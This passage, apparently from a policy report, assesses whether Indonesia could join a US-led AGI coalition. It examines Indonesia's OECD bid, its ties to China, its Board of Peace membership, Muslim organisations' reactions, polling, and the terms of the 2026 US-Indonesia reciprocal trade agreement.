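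Joining the OECD is far more demanding. The members first adopt a roadmap that lists the conditions. The candidate then submits an initial memorandum comparing its laws and practices with more than 200 OECD legal instruments on matters such as bribery, investment, tax, the environment and digital policy. About two dozen expert committees review the country and can ask for reforms. Finally, all existing members must agree to invite the country, and it must ratify the OECD's founding convention.

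Indonesia received its roadmap in 2024 and submitted its memorandum in June 2025. Officials had hoped to finish in about three years, or around 2027. Indonesia remains a candidate, and the committee stage is usually the slowest part.

The OECD's unanimity rule has already caused a political problem for Indonesia, which does not recognise Israel, an OECD member. In April 2024 Israeli officials said that Indonesia would have to establish diplomatic relations before the members decided on its admission, but Indonesia's foreign ministry denied having any plan to do so. A single member can therefore turn a technical application into a dispute over recognition, and a coalition that required all its founders to agree would carry a similar risk.

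Indonesia's application to join the OECD is better evidence than its BRICS membership of how it might behave towards an AGI coalition. The application shows that two successive presidents were willing to let outsiders inspect Indonesian laws and to change some of them in return for investment and status. It doesn't show that Indonesia would accept terms directed against another country, because the OECD does not ask its members to stop trading with China.

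### Dependence on China and the "less free" argument

China has been Indonesia's largest trading partner since 2013. Trade between the two countries exceeded $160 billion in 2025, more than 30 percent of Indonesia's total foreign trade, according to Jessica Liao and Lucas Myers in the Lowy Institute's *Under Prabowo, Indonesia is more active than ever* (2026). China buys commodities from Indonesia and sells it everything from heavy machinery to household goods.

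Mainland China and Hong Kong together now rival Singapore as Indonesia's largest source of foreign investment. Official Indonesian figures for 2024 show about $16 billion from the two, against about $20 billion from Singapore. The true Chinese share could be higher or lower, because companies often route money from elsewhere through Hong Kong and Singapore.

Liao and Myers argue that Prabowo's foreign policy has become more active but less free. Indonesia's budget deficit reached 2.9 percent of GDP in 2025, the widest in two decades outside the pandemic, and its currency has since fallen to record lows. They write that the government treats Beijing as an economic lifeline and hesitates to challenge it because no other partner is large enough to fill the gap. The government has avoided strong measures against the cheap Chinese imports that helped close dozens of textile factories. When China's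 chamber of commerce in Indonesia sent Prabowo a blunt letter about new mining rules in May 2026, ministers postponed planned royalty increases.

Their best-known example is the joint statement that Indonesia and China issued in November 2024, during Prabowo's visit to Beijing, agreeing to pursue joint development in areas of "overlapping claims". China's "nine-dash line", which marks its claims in the South China Sea, cuts into waters off the Natuna Islands where Indonesia has exclusive economic rights. Indonesia had always maintained that it had no dispute with China there, because the line has no basis in international law. By agreeing that claims overlap, Indonesia more or less accepted that China has a claim.

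Indonesia's foreign ministry quickly replied that the statement did not recognise the nine-dash line and that Indonesia's legal position was unchanged. This is a reasonable legal defence because a phrase in a joint statement does not change a maritime boundary. Liao and Myers think the correction came too late because China can keep quoting the text. The episode suggests that Prabowo's circle had not listened to the foreign ministry's lawyers, who would surely have objected to those two words.

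The usual reply to the "less free" argument is that Indonesia is bargaining with both sides. Sulaiman made this case before the Beijing visit, predicting that Prabowo would be more active than Jokowi, work with everyone and commit fully to nobody. Much of what followed fits that prediction. Liao and Myers themselves warn against concluding that Indonesia has sided with Beijing, citing the 2026 trade agreement and defence partnership with the United States. Indonesia signed both when its trade with China was at or near its highest.

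Alexandra, Mantong and colleagues (2025), in *Recalibrating Indonesia’s Foreign Policy*, describe an economy that relies on both Chinese manufacturing and American finance, investment and digital services. They write that neither country offers Indonesia a complete technological solution that is affordable, reliable and strategically comfortable. They accept that relying on both countries makes hedging harder, because a dispute between them would hurt Indonesia whichever side it favoured.

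Since 2024, Indonesia has readily made agreements with Washington but has been cautious about decisions that would directly cost Chinese companies money. This supports a narrow version of the "less free" argument, but not the stronger claim that Beijing now limits whom Indonesia can work with. Even for the narrow version, the evidence is mixed, because the textile industry had problems of its own, including the heavy debts of Sritex, the largest of its companies to go bankrupt. Indonesia would have little trouble with a coalition that only added American technology to what it already buys, but one that required it to remove Chinese AI would force the kind of decision on which it has most often given way to Beijing.

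### India and the United Arab Emirates

India is the best test of whether BRICS membership is compatible with an American-led group, because it belongs to both. It co-founded BRICS, chaired it in 2026, and joined Pax Silica in February of that year. Washington did not ask it to leave BRICS first, and seven months later India hosted Xi at the New Delhi summit. The United Arab Emirates, a BRICS member since 2024, has also joined Pax Silica.

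Neither BRICS nor an allied AGI coalition has rules that forbid Indonesia from belonging to both. BRICS has no treaty that a member could break by joining another group, and Indonesia would not need anyone's permission to sign an agreement with the United States. Other BRICS members might complain, but they have no formal way to punish Indonesia collectively.

In practice, the comparison with India is less encouraging for Indonesia, because American officials can assume that India, unlike Indonesia, will keep its distance from Beijing for its own reasons. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps and kept Chinese suppliers out of its 5G networks. India also meets regularly with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a group concerned largely with China. China accounts for only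 about a ninth of India's trade in goods. Indonesia, by contrast, has welcomed Chinese technology companies, and Liao and Myers report that in August 2026 its ministers discussed plans for Chinese munition, rocket and missile factories in Indonesia.

The Emirates had closer commercial ties to China and had to give some of them up. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the country's leading AI company, in April 2024, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and promised to phase out Chinese equipment. American officials had pressed for these changes because they cared about who could access the technology. The Emirates' entry into BRICS in January 2024 did not stop the deal.

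Pax Silica is also much easier to join than an AGI project would be, because its members do not share the weights of the most advanced models. India's membership shows that Washington will work with a BRICS country on chips and minerals, but an AGI coalition would have to decide whether to trust such a country with secrets. Even routine BRICS contacts would give security officials some reason to worry. The New Delhi Declaration, reprinted in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), counts more than 400 BRICS meetings and other events in India during 2026, for officials, experts, businesses and others. Indonesia could keep AI project staff away from such meetings without leaving BRICS.

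Chinese equipment and investment would be much harder to separate from the project. If the United States followed the Emirati precedent, it would ask Indonesia to remove Chinese hardware from the data centres and networks involved. Indonesia could perhaps do that for one secure site at a tolerable cost, but doing it across the whole economy would mean confronting the companies behind a large part of Indonesia's trade and investment, and probably the Chinese government as well.

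## The Board of Peace and the weight of the largest Muslim-majority state

Indonesia's Chinese equipment may worry security officials, but diplomats have a reason to want the country in an AGI coalition, because its size and mostly Muslim population would make the coalition look more representative. In January 2026 Indonesia joined another American-led body, President Trump's Board of Peace for Gaza, where its membership was useful for a similar reason. Its experience there is a good test of how much its presence helps and what Indonesians will tolerate in return for membership.

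### How many people, and how many Muslims

Indonesia is projected to have 287.9 million people in 2026, or 3.47 percent of the world's population, according to Worldometer's *Most Populous Countries*, which uses the United Nations' latest projections, from 2024. Adding Indonesia would bring the share of the world's population living in Forethought's founding countries to almost 13 percent.

Pakistan has overtaken Indonesia as the country with the most Muslims, or soon will. In 2020, Indonesia had roughly 240 million Muslims, about 12 percent of the world's 2 billion (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues 2025, *Muslim population change*, Pew Research Center). Pakistan had 227 million (Hackett 2025, *Islam was the world's fastest-growing religion from 2010 to 2020*), but its population is growing about twice as fast as Indonesia's.

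By a rough calculation, Indonesia and Pakistan have about the same number of Muslims in 2026. WorldAtlas' *Islamic Countries of the World* puts the Muslim share at around 87 percent in Indonesia and 96 percent in Pakistan, which, with this year's populations, gives about 250 million and 249 million Muslims. The difference is smaller than the error from rounding the percentages, and Pakistan's Muslim population grows by about two million more a year than Indonesia's. Tempo's *10 Countries With Largest Muslim Population; Indonesia Ranks Second* reproduced a ranking that already had Pakistan ahead in 2024.

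Indonesia still has the largest total population of any Muslim-majority country, though it and Pakistan each have about 11 percent of the world's Muslims, if the worldwide total has kept growing at the pace Pew measured up to 2020.

### What the numbers would add to a coalition

An AGI project's decisions, such as which values to train into its system, would affect people in countries that never joined. About a quarter of the world's people are Muslim, yet none of the nine founding countries has a Muslim majority. If Indonesia joined, at least one member government would answer to a mostly Muslim electorate. China would also find it harder to portray the project as a club of rich countries and former colonial powers if Indonesia, which hosted the Bandung conference, were a member.

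Because Indonesia often disagrees with Washington, its approval would be more valuable than Australia's as evidence to outsiders that a project is fair. CSIS reports that Indonesia's position matched China's 78 percent of the time and America's 33 percent between 2008 and 2024, on UN General Assembly votes that the State Department identifies as important to the United States.

There are good objections to all this. The size of Indonesia's population doesn't show whether Indonesians agree with what their president signs. Indonesia's founders chose not to base the state on Islam, and some 37 million Indonesians are not Muslim. The government also has no mandate to speak for Muslims elsewhere. Hackett counts 53 Muslim-majority countries and territories, and they disagree about a great deal.

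Indonesia would bring a coalition elections and a much larger public, which the Gulf states cannot offer. A coalition would not need Indonesia just to have a Muslim-majority member, since the United Arab Emirates and Qatar had already joined Pax Silica and have far more money to spend on data centres. But both are small monarchies, and only about a fifth of the world's Muslims live in the Middle East and North Africa.

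Forethought's voting rules give population very little weight, so Indonesia's free share of the equity would be small. The coalition would get credit for including Indonesia while giving Indonesians almost no say. Critics in Jakarta would quickly notice this, judging by their reaction to the Board of Peace.

### Why Prabowo joined the Board

The Board grew out of Trump's 20-point plan for ending the war in Gaza. It is supposed to supervise the territory's temporary government and reconstruction, while an International Stabilization Force, which the UN Security Council authorised in November 2025, provides security. According to Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia Needs Eyes Wide Open on Trump's Board of Peace* (2026), Trump made himself chairman for life with a veto and asked $1 billion for a permanent seat. Israel is a member, but no Palestinian representative sits on the Board.

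Prabowo signed the charter in Davos on 22 January 2026. The day before, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2026) had announced that eight Muslim-majority countries had decided together to join: Indonesia, the Emirates, Turkey, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Indonesia did not speak for the group. But joining alongside the others probably helped Prabowo at home, since it is harder to accuse a president of abandoning the Palestinians when Egypt and Jordan have signed the same document.

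The government's public explanation was that Indonesia could do more for Palestinians from inside the Board. In the Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia Reaffirms Its Commitment to Palestinian Peace* (2026), foreign minister Sugiono promised to keep the Board focused on Palestinian independence and a two-state solution, and said it would not replace the United Nations. Human Rights Watch thinks Trump does want it to replace the United Nations, and above all to sideline the Security Council.

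Prabowo seems to have had other reasons too. After he met Muslim leaders in February, one of them said the president also saw membership as a way to keep Indonesia out of conflict with the great powers. Asialink's *Indonesia joining the board of peace* mentions analysts who suspected that he wanted more international standing, or hoped to avoid another trade war with the United States. The Board held its first meeting in Washington on 19 February, and Indonesia signed its trade agreement with the United States during the same visit. Tariffs very likely played some part, though the timing doesn't prove that Prabowo joined the Board in exchange for the agreement.

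When Prabowo joined the Board, he accepted worse voting terms than any AGI proposal offers. Since he accepted a foreign chairman for life, he is unlikely to reject an AGI project only because the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The comparison has limits, because Indonesia could leave the Board whenever it liked and had little at stake in most of the Board's decisions. If it left an AGI project, it could lose access to technology that much of its economy had come to rely on.

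### Troops and money

At the February meeting, Prabowo pledged up to 8,000 Indonesian troops, "or more if necessary", according to The Star's *Indonesia pledges up to 8,000 troops to Gaza, deployment in 1-2 months* (2026). That would be two fifths of the planned force of 20,000. The force's American commander also gave Indonesia the deputy commander post. A few days earlier, the foreign ministry had said the troops' role would be strictly humanitarian, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Indonesia says 8,000 troops ready for possible peacekeeping mission in Gaza* (2026).

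The government was much less clear about money. Sugiono told reporters in February that Indonesia had paid nothing and was already a member. He said the $1 billion related only to permanent status, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2026). But he later spoke of paying it in instalments, and the finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, said the money would come from the defence ministry's budget. Prabowo then denied ever promising any money, as ANTARA reported in *Indonesia never pledged US$1 billion to peace board*.

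Many Indonesians found the fee harder to accept than membership itself. Dino Patti Djalal, a former deputy foreign minister, thought the public might be open-minded about joining but that an overwhelming majority would oppose paying. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Troubled Board of Peace* (2026) called membership a "billion-dollar betrayal of the Palestinian cause" and objected that Trump could spend the money as he wished while tens of millions of Indonesians lived in poverty. A board seat in Forethought's project would cost at least ten times as much. Indonesians would get something more tangible for it than they would from the Board of Peace, but a finance minister would still find the sum very hard to defend.

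### How the Muslim organisations reacted

Three organisations matter most here. Nahdlatul Ulama (NU) is Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, and Muhammadiyah is its main counterpart. Both run schools and have mass followings that can affect elections. In 1975 Suharto set up the third, the Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI), a body of clerics from NU, Muhammadiyah and smaller groups.

NU supported the Board early. NU chairman Yahya Cholil Staquf argued that only Trump had taken the initiative on Gaza. Muhammadiyah and MUI were among the Board's strongest critics. In late January an MUI official called it a "clear manifestation of neocolonialism", according to RRI's *Indonesia's Largest Islamic Organization Supports Board of Peace* (2026).

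On 3 February Prabowo invited close to 50 Muslim leaders to the palace to explain his decision to join the Board of Peace. MUI's chairman, Anwar Iskandar, sounded persuaded afterwards. Asked whether MUI now supported participation, he answered, "As long as it is beneficial, then certainly. Why not?" The Star's *Prabowo courts Islamic leaders to support Board of Peace membership amid pushback* (2026) also quotes Yon Machmudi, a Middle East specialist at the University of Indonesia, who took Israel's bombing of Gaza only days after the Board's launch as proof that Indonesia had no influence inside it.

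MUI's support lasted less than four weeks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the next day MUI formally asked the government to leave the Board, as RRI's *U.S.-Israel Attack Iran, MUI Urges Indonesia to Withdraw from BoP* (2026) reported. Students and civil society groups demonstrated outside parliament on 6 March. NU took a milder position. Yahya suggested that Indonesia could declare the Board's agenda on hold until talks to end the war began, according to Chronicle.lu's *Indonesia Says Will Withdraw from Board of Peace*. The government ended up taking a similar position. Prabowo promised to withdraw if he saw no further benefit for Palestinians, and Sugiono said the war had halted all discussions about the Board.

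MUI's influence on Prabowo seems limited. He ignored its call to leave the Board of Peace, and in July he did not attend its large national congress. Fulcrum's *Prabowo and Indonesia's Ulema Council* (2026), by two scholars at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, argues that MUI now matters less to the president than NU and Muhammadiyah do. People affiliated with those two organisations hold cabinet posts, and Prabowo has let both keep mining concessions. Because of these ties, their support for a government policy may not reflect what ordinary Muslims think.

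The same congress asked the government to reduce the harms of AI. The two scholars expect officials to act on the request only if it is popular and useful to the government. Still, MUI is already interested in AI, and an AGI coalition that wanted credit for including Muslims would have to expect MUI's clerics to ask which values the system had learned and which armies were using it.

### Where Indonesia's participation stands

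Ten months after the pledge, Indonesia is still preparing its troops. By late May, none of the five countries that had promised soldiers had sent a significant number, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The ceasefire plan had stalled over Hamas's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal.

On 29 November Israel's caretaker government approved a first deployment, but under a narrower mandate than the Security Council's. Three days later Arrmanatha Nasir, by then foreign minister, said Indonesia was still committed to the mission but was waiting for clarity about what Israel had signed. The Jerusalem Post's *Indonesia awaits clarity on Israel deal for Gaza multinational force* adds that the ministry said discussions about the Board itself remained on hold.

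Pressure to leave has continued. In October Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories, urged Indonesia to reconsider. Later that month Dave Laksono, deputy chair of the parliamentary commission for defence and foreign affairs, said that a UN call to leave deserved consideration, but that membership was entirely the president's decision (CNN Indonesia, *Komisi I DPR*, 2026).

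Indonesia could hardly send peacekeepers before Israel agreed to let them in, and the other countries did no better, so it would be unfair to conclude from this that Indonesia doesn't keep its promises. But the episode does show how Prabowo handles an unpopular commitment. He has kept Indonesia on the board while postponing anything that would require money or risk lives. A peace board can tolerate that for a long time, but an AGI project would have more trouble with a member that stopped paying its share or refused security inspections whenever there was a war in the Middle East.

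Membership did not silence the Board's critics, either. They cared less about how many Muslims lived in the member states than about the absence of Palestinians and the chairman's veto. Yet Albanese's warning supports part of the legitimacy argument. In The Jerusalem Post's *Indonesia should reconsider involvement with Board of Peace, Francesca Albanese says*, she objects that Indonesia's involvement "risks to normalize a very abnormal mechanism", which it could only do if Indonesia's presence made the Board look more acceptable. An AGI coalition could expect a similar but modest benefit, and joining would hurt Prabowo politically at home if Indonesia seemed to have no influence.

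### Israel as a fellow member

Indonesia has no diplomatic relations with Israel, a founding signatory of Pax Silica. If an AGI coalition grew out of that group, Indonesia would be joining a project that Israel had helped to start. If the coalition followed Forethought's plan, the problem would be smaller at first, because Israel is not among the plan's nine founders.

Indonesia's membership of the Board shows that it is willing to sit in the same organisation as Israel, which it does not recognise. In a 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Prabowo acknowledged Israel's security needs, which broke with decades of Indonesian policy. CSIS points out that the Palestinian cause has a lower profile in Indonesia than in Malaysia, whose government has openly supported Hamas. The Palestine Liberation Organization is the only Palestinian organisation that Indonesia allows to keep an office there.

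Prabowo could defend sitting with Israel on the Board because the subject was Gaza and he could claim to be helping Palestinians, but he would have no such defence in a technology project. Working with Israel would be harder to defend than sharing membership with it. Indonesian and Israeli delegates can attend the same meeting without much contact, whereas an AGI project might have their engineers working on the same model, or give Israel's armed forces access to it. If Israel then used the coalition's AI in Gaza or against Iran, Indonesians would say their own money had helped pay for it.

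A coalition that admitted members by majority vote could avoid a repeat of the OECD dispute over recognition. Indonesia might also ask for a written guarantee that joining did not imply recognition, and for control over which military uses its contribution supported. Washington would give up almost nothing by granting the guarantee, but even close allies would find it difficult to obtain that kind of control.

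MUI had just given the Board its conditional support, but withdrew it in March because of a war the Board did not cause. No clause could have protected Prabowo from that. Any organisation led by the United States could lose support in the same way, even one with no Israeli member.

### What Indonesians tell pollsters

The best-known evidence on Indonesian attitudes to the great powers comes from the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, which surveys policymakers, academics, business executives and people from civil society every year. It asks them whether Southeast Asia should choose China or the United States if it had to align with one of them. More than 70 percent of the Indonesian respondents chose China in both 2024 and 2025. The survey has roughly 2,000 respondents across the region, so each result reflects a few hundred Indonesians at most.

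The 2026 edition shows why such numbers should not discourage an American negotiator. Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute, reports that 66.3 percent of Singaporean respondents chose China, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier, while 76.8 percent of Filipino respondents chose the United States. Yet both countries have signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Singapore still lets American forces use its bases. Respondents had to make a choice that hedging governments work hard to avoid, so their answers are a poor guide to which agreements those governments will sign. Singapore's 19-point swing in one year also suggests that respondents were reacting to recent events, probably including Trump's tariffs.

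An elite survey indicates what the people who advise ministers, write editorials and run companies are likely to think. They would have more influence on a treaty than the average voter, particularly since foreign policy barely mattered in Indonesia's 2024 election. But the respondents are not a random sample of voters or even of the elite, so Prabowo could not use the survey to predict how voters would react, and a change between two years may only mean that different people answered.

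The general public does not share the elite's clear preference for China. In a 2024 Gallup survey cited by CSIS, 29 percent of Indonesians approved of China's leadership and 49 percent disapproved, while 24 percent approved of U.S. leadership and 58 percent disapproved. The survey measured approval of each country's leaders, which is not the same as choosing to align with that country, and it predates Trump's return to office and the attack on Iran.

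Indonesians are much more enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 80 percent said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos polls Indonesians online, so its sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People who like AI products also may not support a treaty about AGI.

A president who wanted to join could make use of that enthusiasm. In a 2021 Lowy Institute poll, Indonesians ranked protecting citizens abroad, strengthening the economy and protecting jobs as their top foreign policy priorities. Prabowo would have a better chance of winning support for membership if he presented it as a source of technology and work rather than as a partnership with the United States. But he would start with less public support than when he joined the Board, since his approval rating fell from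 81 percent in November 2025 to 51 percent in July 2026.

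## The 2026 trade agreement with the United States as a sample of membership terms

On 19 February 2026, the day the Board of Peace first met, Prabowo signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Indonesia on Reciprocal Trade* (ART) in Washington. Much of it covers matters other than tariffs. Indonesia promised to control where American technology goes after it arrives, to consult Washington about its telecoms suppliers, to open its minerals to American companies and, in some circumstances, to copy American trade restrictions on other countries. An AGI coalition would want most of these things from its members, so the ART is the best available sample of what Washington asks of a partner and what Jakarta will sign.

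Jakarta may not ratify such terms. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described the ART as "proposed" on 7 October, and neither government appears to have announced since then that the agreement is in force.

*Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, 2026) gives the document's title as "Toward a New Golden Age for the US–Indonesia Alliance". Less than two months later, Indonesian diplomats were resisting American overflights, partly because allowing them might look like an alliance.

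### What each side traded

Under the 2026 agreement, the United States confirmed the 19 percent tariff on Indonesian goods agreed in July 2025, in place of the threatened 32 percent. In exchange, according to Stratfor's *Indonesia, U.S.: 19% Tariff Deal Includes Third Country 'Poison Pill' Safeguard* (2026), Indonesia agreed to drop its own tariffs on roughly 99 percent of American exports and to relax its rules on import licences and local content. The United States would charge no reciprocal tariff on 1,819 Indonesian products.

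Indonesia also agreed to "support and facilitate" purchases worth up to $33 billion, including $15 billion for energy, $13.5 billion for aircraft and related goods and services, and $4.5 billion for farm products. The total is large compared with Indonesia's 2025 imports from the United States, which were about $9.9 billion excluding oil and gas. But the totals are only indicative. The agreement sets annual minimums for a list of farm goods, but missing one is not a breach if Washington finds that no Indonesian trade barrier caused the shortfall.

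A further clause commits Indonesia to "endeavor" to bring about $10 billion of investment in the United States. A board seat in Forethought's AGI project would also cost $10 billion. Indonesia could reasonably ask for a stake in such a project to count towards the total.

### Copying American restrictions on other countries

Article 5.1 is the most demanding clause in the agreement. It applies when the United States restricts imports of a good or service from a third country and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security. Washington "intends" to notify Indonesia, which must then adopt or keep "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect". The article does not name China, but Washington imposes such measures most often on China. Because the article covers services, an American ban on Chinese AI services could lead to a request that Indonesia ban them too.

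Indonesia's main protection is that the matching measure has to address a shared concern "identified by the Parties", which presumably means that both governments must agree the concern is shared. If Jakarta denied sharing it, it could argue that the duty never arose. An American negotiator would probably reply that a partner that rejects every concern is not acting with the "goodwill" that the same sentence of the agreement calls for.

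The article also covers companies in Indonesia that third countries own or control. At Washington's request, Indonesia must act against these companies' unfair practices if the practices lead to cheap exports to the United States or displace American exports. Chinese-owned factories are the obvious target. Jakarta has more freedom here, since it need only act in accordance with its national interest and its own laws.

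Article 3.3 is one of two other articles that concern Indonesia's future agreements with other countries. It obliges Indonesia to communicate with Washington before entering into a new digital trade agreement that would jeopardise "essential U.S. interests". Indonesia does not need permission, and the text does not define essential interests or specify who judges them. Lawyers could dispute whether the article covers an organisation such as China's WAICO.

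Under Article 5.3, the United States may terminate the ART if Indonesia makes a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential American interests, and consultations fail. It may then also bring back the tariff from its executive order of 2 April 2025, which was 32 percent for Indonesia. Stratfor calls this clause a poison pill.

The first test may come from Indonesia's trade agreement with the European Union, which both sides still have to ratify. In November 2026 the coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, credited American tariffs with speeding up that agreement (Antara News, *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU trade deal, Airlangga says*, 2026). Washington is unlikely to regard a European deal as a threat in itself, but there could still be friction over cheese names. The ART protects American exporters' use of certain names,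 while the EU usually asks its partners to reserve some for European producers.

### Controlling American technology

For an AGI coalition, the technology clauses are the most relevant part of the agreement. In Article 5.2, Indonesia agreed to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List and with people and companies under US Treasury sanctions. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, including Huawei and many other Chinese technology companies. The clause goes further than American export law, which mainly controls goods with some American content. On a broad reading, Indonesia would be discouraging its companies from buying Huawei's own products.

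The same article requires Indonesia to set up a system for screening foreign investment for national security risks. It must also align with American export controls and make sure its companies do not "backfill" them by selling sanctioned buyers what American companies no longer can.

Annex III, which has the same legal force as the main text, sets out how this should work. Its Article 5.3 requires Indonesia to stop anyone from re-exporting controlled American goods, or passing them to someone else within Indonesia, without any required authorisation from the Commerce Department. Indonesia must also screen its data on these goods, share the data with American authorities, create civil and criminal penalties, and cooperate on end-use checks, in which officials verify that a product is where the exporter said it would be and that the declared customer is using it.

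A coalition would need rules much like these to keep track of its chips. However, these rules leave a gap because they apply only when goods move. A company that lets a Chinese customer remotely use its chips in a Jakarta data centre has not obviously exported or transferred anything.

Under Article 5.2 of Annex III, Indonesia may use only communications equipment suppliers that do not compromise the security of its networks, including 5G, satellites and undersea cables, and must consult the United States on which suppliers fail that standard. The annex names no company and does not require Indonesia to agree with the United States, but it would be awkward for Indonesia to ask for Washington's opinion of Huawei and then ignore it. A similar rule requires Indonesia to protect the digital logistics systems of its ports and commercial fleet against access by other foreign governments.

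In return, the United States promises very little. If it decides that Indonesia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers export controls and investment reviews. Indonesia receives no quota of chips, no deadline for licences and no right to complain about a refusal.

Washington's actions since then show that the promise guarantees little. In late November 2026, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, was preparing a response to tighter American controls on AI chips, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Four days later, the United States said it was ready to work with Indonesia on secure exports of AI, or "superintelligence", as Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported. The second announcement is good news for Jakarta,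 but it offers Indonesia trade in American technology without a part in developing it.

### Minerals and mining investors

Article 6.1 gives American investors the same treatment as Indonesian ones in critical minerals, those a state considers essential and whose supply it fears losing. This applies at every stage from exploration to export. The article also covers electricity, telecommunications and infrastructure, so an American company could invoke it to build a data centre and its power plant. In return, Washington will work through its state lenders "to consider" financing such investments.

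Freeport-McMoRan, a large American mining investor, benefited immediately from the agreement. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the company signed a memorandum with Indonesia to extend its licence and expand operations around Grasberg, the world's second-largest copper mine.

Article 6.1 of Annex III also requires Indonesia to lift its limits on selling industrial commodities, including critical minerals, to the United States. Taken literally, this would include the unprocessed ores that Indonesia refuses to export, but the article does not mention ore, and officials could claim that it means processed metal. Trade minister Budi Santoso seems to see no contradiction. In October he promoted the ART to American investors while describing domestic processing as a government priority.

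The annex also requires Indonesia to hold foreign-owned processing plants to its mining quotas, to stop excess production of nickel, cobalt, bauxite, copper, tin and manganese. Chinese companies own much of Indonesia's nickel processing, so this is another clause aimed at China without naming it. Complying would require the kind of decision that Prabowo's government has tended to avoid.

### How much the qualifiers protect Indonesia

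The agreement softens Indonesia's obligations on the Entity List, evasion of American duties and shipping with the words "in accordance with its domestic laws and regulations" or similar wording. The clause on aligning with export controls has a weaker qualifier, "through its domestic regulatory process". The clauses on investment screening, trusted suppliers, end-use checks and mineral exports have no such qualifier.

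A qualifier of this kind lets a government carry out a duty in its own way and gives it a respectable reason to decline anything its laws do not allow. It also has political value for Jakarta. The State Department made a similar concession in 1952, too late to save the cabinet, but the ART included the reassurance from the start.

A qualifier is less useful against Washington. Under Article 7.3, a party that considers the other in breach may act under its own domestic law, after consultations "when practicable". The enforcement section does not provide for a tribunal, so no neutral judge would rule on what a qualifier means. The same article allows either side to impose additional tariffs to protect its economic or national security. Either side can end the agreement under Article 7.4 with 30 days' notice. Indonesia may therefore have the better legal argument about a qualifier and still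 face a tariff.

### 214 duties against nine

Indonesian critics complain that the agreement is one-sided. Denny Indrayana, a constitutional lawyer and former deputy minister of law, counted 214 duties for Indonesia and nine for the United States. The main text supports the general point, as it uses "shall" to bind the United States alone only three times: to apply the lower tariff, to work on easing defence trade, and to work through its lenders on possible financing. The United States separately "commits" to a scheme for duty-free textiles, with the volume tied to how much American cotton and fibre Indonesia buys.

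Counting each side's duties is a crude way to measure the bargain. Some of Indonesia's duties are small, such as having a plan to destroy its stockpiles of pangolin scales. Others, such as banning goods made with forced labour, are things a government might want to do anyway. A single American promise to cut a 32 percent tariff could outweigh dozens of these duties for Indonesian workers. The weakness of that promise is a better objection to the agreement than the number of Indonesian duties, because Article 7.3 lets the United States add new tariffs whenever it finds a security reason.

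Kusman and Moeljadi (2026) begin *Indonesia's sovereignty at risk* with Sukarno's warning that political independence means little without economic sovereignty, and with his 1964 doctrine that a nation also needs economic self-reliance and cultural dignity. By that standard, Indonesia's promises to follow another country's export controls would be objectionable no matter how many obligations Washington accepted in return.

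The government defends the deal mainly by its results. At an investment summit in October, Airlangga called the ART central to widening market access, and Budi said it would give companies more certainty. Airlangga's claim is plausible, because Indonesia had much more to lose from a tariff war than the United States did. It exported $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025 and ran an $8.6 billion trade surplus with it in the first half of 2026. Budi's claim looks weak after what happened to the tariffs.

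### What happened to the tariffs

On 20 February, the day after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for his reciprocal tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for both the 32 percent rate Indonesia had bargained to avoid and the 19 percent rate it had accepted instead. It also undermined the penalty in Article 5.3, which depends on reviving a rate from the same executive order.

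Trump quickly imposed a temporary tariff under a different law, which allows such tariffs for up to 150 days. After it expired in July, Indonesia faced a 10 percent duty over forced labour. Business groups expected exporters that rely on the American market to suffer most, according to Juwita's *Indonesia seeks better US tariff terms after 10% forced-labor duty* (2026). The ART had given Indonesia two years from its entry into force to ban imports made with forced labour, but it didn't stop Washington from charging a duty in the meantime.

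By late July Indonesia was lobbying for a palm oil exemption from the new duties, as Antara News' *Indonesia seeks US tariff exemption for palm oil exports* (2026) reported. The zero rates in the ART applied to the reciprocal tariff and gave Indonesia no automatic relief from a duty with another legal basis.

The latest change came on 25 November. After an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, USTR (2026), the office of the US trade representative, found that the practices of 14 economies, including Indonesia's, burden American commerce. It proposed new tariffs, capped at 18 percent for Indonesia, which cannot take effect until after a public hearing on 25 January 2027. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) explains that the office set each rate to account for existing duties of the same type, so Indonesia would not simply pay 18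 percent on top of the 10 percent for forced labour. In June, Jakarta had forecast a final rate of 18 percent, subject to talks (Antara News' *RI predicts US will charge 18 pct tariff after talks* (2026)).

In Antara News' *Indonesia sees US tariff proposal as opportunity for manufacturers* (2026), a spokesperson for Airlangga's ministry even presented the proposal as an opportunity for Indonesian makers of textiles, footwear and metal products, because some competitors would face higher rates. Vietnam's could reach 35 percent and India's 25 percent. But Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Bangladesh would have the same cap as Indonesia, and India's would fall to 17 percent if it finished its own deal with Washington.

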